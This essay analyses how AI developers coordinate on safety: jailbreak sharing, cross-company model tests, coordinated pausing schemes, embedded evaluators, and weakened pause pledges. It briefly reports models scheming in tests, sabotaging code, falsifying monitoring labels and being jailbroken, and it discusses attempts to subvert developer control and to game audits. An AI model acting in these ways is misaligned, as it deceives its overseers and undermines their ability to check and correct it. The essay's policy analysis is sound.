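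But an invention makes a model safer only if the model's developer uses it, so adoption can be a weakest-link problem even though discovery is not. A coalition can make adoption more likely by finding methods that have few drawbacks for developers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the models' general capability. Even a developer that cares little about safety might adopt a method like that.

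Precautions against a company's own accidents reduce the total risk even when only some developers take them, but the others limit how far it can fall. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 27%. If two of them cut their own risk to 1%, the combined risk falls to 12%, and if the third does the same, it falls to 3%. The first two can therefore remove more than half of the danger by themselves, but they can't get the total below the third developer's 10%.

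Partial adoption does less to prevent misuse, because attackers can choose which model to use. If two developers train their models to refuse to help with a biological weapon and a third does not, an attacker will use the third developer's model. The same is true if the third developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download. But a holdout can undermine the others' safeguards only if it already has the dangerous capability. If the members of a coalition are a year ahead of every holdout, withholding the capability gives everyone else up to a year to prepare. Partial adoption may also fail to slow the frontier, since one fast developer can keep pushing it forward.

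### Sharing what goes wrong

Of these measures, the benefit of sharing reports of attacks and failures comes closest to growing in proportion to the number of developers who take part. Each developer sees different users and different mistakes, so each new participant has new information to share, although later reports will increasingly repeat earlier ones.

The main scheme of this kind belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The second is threats, such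 as signs that someone is trying to break into a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could include a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum even though it has resisted a coordinated slowdown. A company that refuses one commitment may accept another that is less demanding and gives it access to five rivals' reports. Some of the sharing also protects the members' businesses. According to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting distillation by Chinese competitors.

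The evidence that the scheme has made AI safer comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models more secure. The update gives no numbers and doesn't describe any attack that the sharing prevented. Rivals can evidently share sensitive information for a year without the arrangement collapsing, but it is unclear how much danger this has averted.

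The total also depends on what members hold back. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notices to a government. Companies would use the voluntary channel for near misses that don't require a formal notice. This seems sensible, but the most instructive failures are often the most embarrassing, and a voluntary scheme can't force companies to disclose them.

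One company is enough to find a jailbreak, but if it works on several companies' models, each of them has to block it, because an attacker can use whichever model remains unprotected. Forum members therefore have a reason to warn holdouts too, and the Forum plans to try sharing reports with frontier companies outside its membership. But a holdout that gets the warnings anyway has less reason to join and contribute its own.

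### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The two OpenAI models refused less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

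In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of either company's models seemed seriously misaligned.

These results can't rank the companies, because each company knew its own models better than its rival's. OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions, since it may not have tested every model in the same way. The results also don't show how the models behave in ordinary use, because the tests deliberately put them in difficult situations. They are more useful for seeing whether a rival's tests reveal anything that a company's own missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its own existing research priorities, but that some tests covered situations it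 had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing. That is a modest gain from one extra tester. If five developers tested each other's models, each model could have four outside testers, each with its own ideas about what might go wrong.

Such cooperation can be fragile. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. But OpenAI ran its tests through the public interface that customers use, so a coalition can do some of this testing without the other company's agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Outsiders who test a holdout's public models can warn its customers, but they can't test the models before release or make the holdout fix them.

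### Keeping a dangerous discovery quiet

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on a more sensitive matter, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks.

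Here, too, different parts of the work fall into different classes. One careful discoverer can warn the defenders, but keeping the weakness secret requires restraint from everyone who finds it. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third developer with similar models could probably find them too. The companies more or less conceded this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs."

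The secrecy therefore gives defenders time, which they have to use to move to newer standards. These are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they do not share the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. But each bank, hospital and government office has to move its own systems too, and the two companies can't do that for them.

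Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge how urgent the problem was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. Without that information, people speculated online, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

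They also argued against slowing legitimate research of this kind, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. The argument is good when early discovery gives defenders a head start. But it also suits companies that want to continue, and on its own it would justify almost any dangerous research that a rival might also do.

### A coalition that screens DNA orders

Makers of synthetic DNA have tried a weakest-link measure for much longer. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by post, and a malicious buyer could order the pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check their buyers and compare every gene order with a database of dangerous pathogens. The five had 80% of the market, according to the Center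 for Genetics and Society's *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*.

By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still puts their share at about 80% and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. Both estimates are rough, since some companies outside the consortium may screen too. But the coalition has evidently lasted, even though screening costs its members money and some competitors don't do it.

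It is much less clear that screening stops anyone. Even if the members caught every dangerous order, a buyer who tried sellers at random, in proportion to their market share, would have a 67% chance of reaching one that does not screen within five attempts, and an 89% chance within ten. A buyer who looked up the list of members would need only one attempt. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology, adds that American law did not require a company to do anything about a worrying order. Guidance suggested telling the FBI, but a company could refuse the order without reporting it, leaving the buyer free to try elsewhere.

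The best evidence comes from an experiment in late 2023, when a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. The buyer used a false name and had no connection with influenza research, and the team lightly disguised the orders. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that 36 of the 38 shipped DNA, enough to make the virus three times over. Only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026).

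So a buyer whom one company turned away could easily have gone to another. But the buyer would rarely have needed to, because the screening was poor. Esvelt's *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* reports that the fragments were easy to get even from companies that check their orders. The consortium tests companies' screening when they join but, according to EBRC, does not retest it. AI developers that promise to block dangerous uses could have the same problem. They would need to know that their own safeguards work before worrying about a developer that hasn't made the promise.

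The US government has not closed the gap. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding, but that an executive order in mid-2025 overrode that requirement. Universal screening would still be worth having, though it would mainly stop people who need to buy DNA from a company. A sophisticated state could make its own.

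### Does shared safety work speed up AI?

Some people worry that a coalition that pools its safety research will also make AI more capable, and so bring the danger closer. A model that reliably does what its developer wants is a better product and a more useful assistant for building the next model. In its account of the 2025 tests, OpenAI concluded that training models to reason helps with both safety and general capability, which gives this worry some support. Sharing information about "capabilities of concern" could also reveal to a rival which valuable abilities are within reach.

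The Forum addresses this by letting members use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards, monitoring and safety tests. This rule is fairly easy to follow with a list of jailbreaks, which has little other use. It is harder to follow with a training method, because a researcher who has learned why the method works can't forget that when working on the next product.

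Shared work can be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI, as long as it speeds up safety research more. In the two-firm model, racing firms advance at a speed of 1 and safety research at 0.5, so the gap between them grows by 0.5 per unit of time. If a shared method adds 0.1 to the speed of safety research and 0.05 to the speed of the race, the gap grows by only 0.45. If it adds the same 0.1 to safety research but 0.2 to the race, the gap grows by 0.6, and the coalition would have done better to keep the method to itself.

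Sharing a safety method has less effect if other developers would soon have found it anyway. This is probably true of methods that make products more reliable, because developers have a commercial reason to invent them. Sharing such a method speeds up the race only a little, but it also does little for safety. A coalition gets more from pooling work that no company would fund for commercial reasons, such as tests for deception or records of failed safeguards. That work is also the least likely to help anyone build a more powerful model.

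## What would developers have to promise, and how could others check?

Slowing down together requires more agreement than exchanging jailbreaks. Developers have to agree on when to slow, what to stop doing and how to tell whether a rival has stopped. The most detailed design, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), proposes that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, pause whenever a model fails, and resume once they have dealt with the danger the test found. The open letter of that year had asked for a six-month pause regardless of test results.

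### A failed test, step by step

Suppose developers A, B and C have hired the same outside auditor. They have agreed that a model fails if it breaks into a well-defended test network in more than one of ten attempts. The auditor tests a model that A is still training, and the model gets in three times.

A stops training the model, postpones training similar ones and holds back their release. The auditor tells B and C which test the model failed, without revealing how A built it. B is training a model of similar size and kind, so it stops too. B also restricts access to a similar model it already sells, losing revenue because of a model it has never seen. A and B both stop publishing related research, which might help someone else build the same kind of model. C's models are much smaller, so C continues training.

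C can carry on only because its models don't count as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by architecture, size, training data or computing power, but they leave the definition open. This is a large gap, because a narrow definition would have let B carry on too, while a broad one would stop companies whose models are harmless.

During the pause, A isolates the model and guards it against theft. The auditor tries to find out why the model failed, and A retrains it and adds safeguards. Passing the original test should not be enough for A to resume. If the model's true success rate is 20%, it has a 38% chance of passing that test by luck. If A left the model unchanged and retook the test up to three times, it would have a 76% chance of passing. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest harder and more varied tests for resuming. If passing required no break-ins in thirty attempts, the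 unchanged model would pass about once in 800 tries.

Because A's failure also stops B, B has a reason to help A make its models safer. But the scheme gives companies reasons to cheat. A developer might train its models to do well on the tests, though auditors can make this harder by keeping some tests secret. A leading company might fake a failure to hold its rivals back, and a company that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up. A developer could also release a different model from the one the auditor tested. OpenAI's own documentation shows this happened with GPT-4, though no pause depended on it. Auditors could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released models.

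Even an honest pause in large-scale training may achieve less than it seems to. If A's researchers spend the pause improving their methods on small models, they can apply what they learned when training resumes, and capabilities may then jump.

### Who would make them stop?

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | How rivals learn of a failure | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
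|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published test results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

The example above used a mutual auditor, but pausing could instead be voluntary, in which case A might not publish the result, and B could ignore it if A did. Under a pausing agreement, A would have to tell B, but B could still pay the contractual penalty and carry on. If the pause cost B $3 billion in sales and the penalty were $1 billion, B would probably pay. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue for this reason. A regulator could impose fines and demand documents, but passing a law giving it these powers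 would take time, and developers might lobby to weaken it.

Alaga and Schuett wanted a legal duty eventually, but they thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what developers might accept. An auditor also suits a coalition because hidden progress undermines restraint, and rivals may be more willing to show their unreleased models to an auditor than to one another. The versions differ, too, in how competition law would treat them.

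In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, which has since become the non-profit METR. METR has now done part of that job. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Even Meta, which later resisted a slowdown, took part. But this was a pilot assessment, and the companies had not agreed to pause if METR found something alarming.

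### Promises that wait for each other

In coordinated pausing, a failed test triggers the pause. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to pause depended instead on what its rivals did. It argued in a post called "When AI Builds Itself" that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) quotes the condition as covering "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

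If OpenAI had made the same promise, both companies could have kept racing without breaking their word, since neither would have seen the other stop. Requiring verification makes this deadlock worse, because each company then waits for evidence that the other has stopped, and that evidence can't exist until one of them stops.

Two companies could avoid either having to stop first by each promising to stop on a set date, for example 1 March, if the other has signed the same promise by then. Both could sign in February while still racing. After 1 March, each could extend its pause month by month as long as evaluators confirm that the other kept to the agreement in the previous month. A company whose rival cheats would then lose about a month of progress before it could respond.

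Developers can also agree that the limit takes effect after an event that doesn't depend on either of them acting first, such as a failed test or a government warning. Or they can agree that it applies to everyone once any member's model reaches a stated capability.

Anthropic's statement had none of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that there were no agreed thresholds for what counted as too fast, and no body with the standing to call a pause. Anthropic planned to bring companies and governments together to discuss such questions. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can check compliance with those treaties by counting missiles, but it is much less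 clear what they would count at an AI company.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. The condition supports his suspicion somewhat, because a company risks little by promising to stop only if several competitors in several countries agree to stop too. But a company that sincerely feared being the only one to stop would have set much the same condition.

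In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that could not deadlock in this way, because it required no promise in return. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The commitment was weak because OpenAI would decide whether the trigger had occurred. It would have had to conclude that a competitor was both careful and likely to win, when its staff and investors had strong incentives to think otherwise. An honest disagreement over whether the competitor's chance of success was 45% or 55% would also have changed the answer. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the commitment.

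### What to limit, and when

Releases of new models are the easiest thing to limit, because anyone can see them. But a company that holds back its best model can still use it to build the next, and an unreleased model can do harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach arose long before outsiders usually test a model.

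Developers could instead limit the computing power they use for training. Companies already measure this, and the cloud providers that supply much of it could help enforce a limit. But models also improve because researchers find better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and these improvements. Methods seem to have been improving faster at Anthropic. METR studied the company's progress this autumn and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A cap on compute would slow Anthropic down, but it would not address the faster improvement in methods.

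A limit on automated research would address that source directly. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by Jeremy Howard, who does not want to slow such research but thinks it would be easy to do. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier then could not advance. This seems wrong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead. A coalition would need a limit that applied to all its members.

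The limit would also have to be severe. In Cotra's simple model, researchers have to get four times as much work done to find better methods twice as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers nine times as productive, their methods improve three times as fast. If the company halves that ninefold gain, methods still improve 2.1 times as fast. To halve the speedup in methods, from three times to one and a half, the company has to give up three quarters of the productivity gain.

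Developers must then agree on what triggers the limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, already includes a numerical threshold. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. This definition still leaves much room for argument, as what followed shows.

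In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR also read a private version, which was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic's share-offering documents stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, thinks the study shows that Anthropic had already passed that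 threshold.

Better measurement will not settle such disputes soon. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that progress had reached 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty stays in the same proportion, any estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 leaves it unclear whether the true figure is above or below two. A company that wants to keep going can cite the low end of the range. Developers would therefore have to agree beforehand whose estimate counts, and whether the limit applies once the central estimate reaches it or once the upper, more cautious end of the range does.

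Deciding when to end the limit is harder still. If it lasts until everyone agrees that the models are safe, it may never end, and developers will be reluctant to sign. If it lasts for a fixed period, it may end while the danger remains. As a compromise, the limit could lapse after, say, three months unless an outside auditor renewed it. The auditor would still have discretion but would have to justify continuing the limit.

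### Letting evaluators in

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments." Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators access on quite different terms.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The access is meant to let outsiders judge evidence that Anthropic won't publish, such as details of its training and computing power.

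OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and probably also test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

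| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up research | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Independence | METR took no payment for its study of pace, but used free AI services | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff and any extra access |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove confidential information |
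| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected theirs, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The two companies' terms are fairly similar on redaction but differ more in scope and in what evaluators can do with what they hear. Mowshowitz quotes a condition that bars Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a training run that broke a pacing agreement, Apollo would have to find other evidence or report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish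 them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it would help a company that was breaking a pacing agreement.

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is a useful safeguard because at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see everything, but it would not help a rival.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

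The worry about METR's independence is hard to answer, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. But METR's conduct so far counts against it. In November, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had been right about its own threshold, just as the company was preparing to sell shares. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have softened the criticism or waited.

### What evaluators can learn about pace

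METR's study of pace is the best available test of what evaluators can find out. Over eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's records of computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They also studied staff surveys and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when they included other developers' models.

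If Anthropic had promised to slow down by a tenth and kept its promise, the change would have been within METR's margin of error. If it had promised to halve its pace and done so, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.95, with a range of 0.75 to 1.4, just below the current range. METR also had a year of results to work with, and a coalition could not wait that long to learn whether a member had slowed down.

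Evaluators could check a limit on specific activities much faster than a limit on the rate of progress. Someone with access to the records of a company's computer clusters could see within days whether a large training run had stopped. Developers who want others to trust them should therefore promise to limit specific activities, even if their main concern is the rate of progress.

Reporting adds another delay. METR began its work on 12 August and published on 5 November, twelve weeks later. If a company had agreed to develop AI at half speed and started cheating on the first day of that period, it would have gained six weeks of full-speed progress before a rival could read about it. An auditor that notified the other members directly, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, could cut most of that delay.

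A rival would also have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a fair reason, and it will apply to almost any good evidence about the pace of AI R&D, because the details that would convince a competitor are often the ones it could copy.

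An evaluator that works inside both companies could get around this by comparing their records privately and publishing only whether each had kept to the limit. METR is the obvious candidate, since it now works with both. But its work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour and monitoring, not pace, and the other three assessors aren't studying pace either. OpenAI has published some data on how well its models predict text over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. The data give outsiders a rough idea of the company's progress, though OpenAI chose what to release.

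METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, but some cheating would be hard to catch even with much better access. A secret training run at the frontier would need so many chips and engineers that an evaluator with the company's full records would probably notice it. A few researchers testing a new method on a small model would be much easier to miss, and they could save what they learned until the limit ended.

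## Have voluntary safety commitments held?

Developers would need less monitoring if they could trust one another's promises. Since 2023, they have made a series of public safety promises. They have kept many of those that required little of them, but the leading companies have weakened their promises about pausing.

### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models from theft. Like the accord of September 2026, the commitments were not legally binding.

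In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

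The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cutoff. The scoring was generous in other respects, such as giving companies that make no images or audio full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio.

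A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government. Some of the promises were also too vague to break. The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their scores, partly because a phrase like "empowering trust and safety teams" doesn't commit a company to anything definite.

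At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They were a more international group than the White House signatories, and included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the level at which the company considered risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below that level.

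*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 12 companies that had adopted such frameworks by March 2026, so at least four of the 16 signatories had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai still had not published a framework in June, sixteen months after the deadline, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but the framework helps only if the company follows it when doing so hurts its business. Every signatory promised not to develop a model it could not make safe, which in effect meant agreeing to pause in some circumstances. Anthropic had made a similar promise the year before but has since withdrawn it.

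### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling", delay the release of new models, or both if a model became too capable for the safeguards that were ready.

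Anthropic's testing schedule was meant to leave enough time to pause before a model became dangerous. The company would test a model each time its effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so if they worked, a model could not become dangerous between tests. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

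This promise did not depend on what competitors did. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that dangerous models elsewhere would not justify its own, because accepting that justification could lead to a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic later widened the exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

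In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could double the pace of AI progress.

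| Situation | 2023 policy | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead, but its safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards, but Anthropic does not | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close rival races without safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

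The bottom row matters most to a coalition because one careless holdout near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, even if every other developer is careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it would still be free to pause. It also kept its existing safeguards and promised new public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

### The company's reasons and its critics

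Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and by the time the studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards were more than any single company could put in place alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation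 RAND, which considers it impossible at present to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not noticing danger. If the company announced that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. One threshold was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and had become more subjective than it would like. The new policy has no such threshold.

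In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound them in advance. Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear", but has since explained that this meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz also fears that Anthropic can now excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse competitor, and that other companies will become less willing to make sacrifices.

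Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks people should still hold the company to account. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they also think something was lost, because a pause that hurt Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious.

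Anthropic is probably right that it would have lost its position by pausing alone, without stopping anyone else. But that was also true in 2023, when it explicitly refused to treat other companies' recklessness as an excuse. It says it had hoped governments would be helping by now, and their slowness is a real change in circumstances. Still, it had not made the promise conditional on their help, and it withdrew the promise because it expected competitive pressure that had not yet arrived.

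Anthropic could also change its terms easily. Its board could approve a new version after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and competitors had no say. It had already made a smaller change in 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic may have had good reasons both times, but a rival that slowed down because of such a promise would be relying on a text that Anthropic could rewrite.

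### Four leading companies weakened the same promise

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. All four had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

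The finding is part of an index for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. They used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades, on an American scale from A+ to F:

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
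| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
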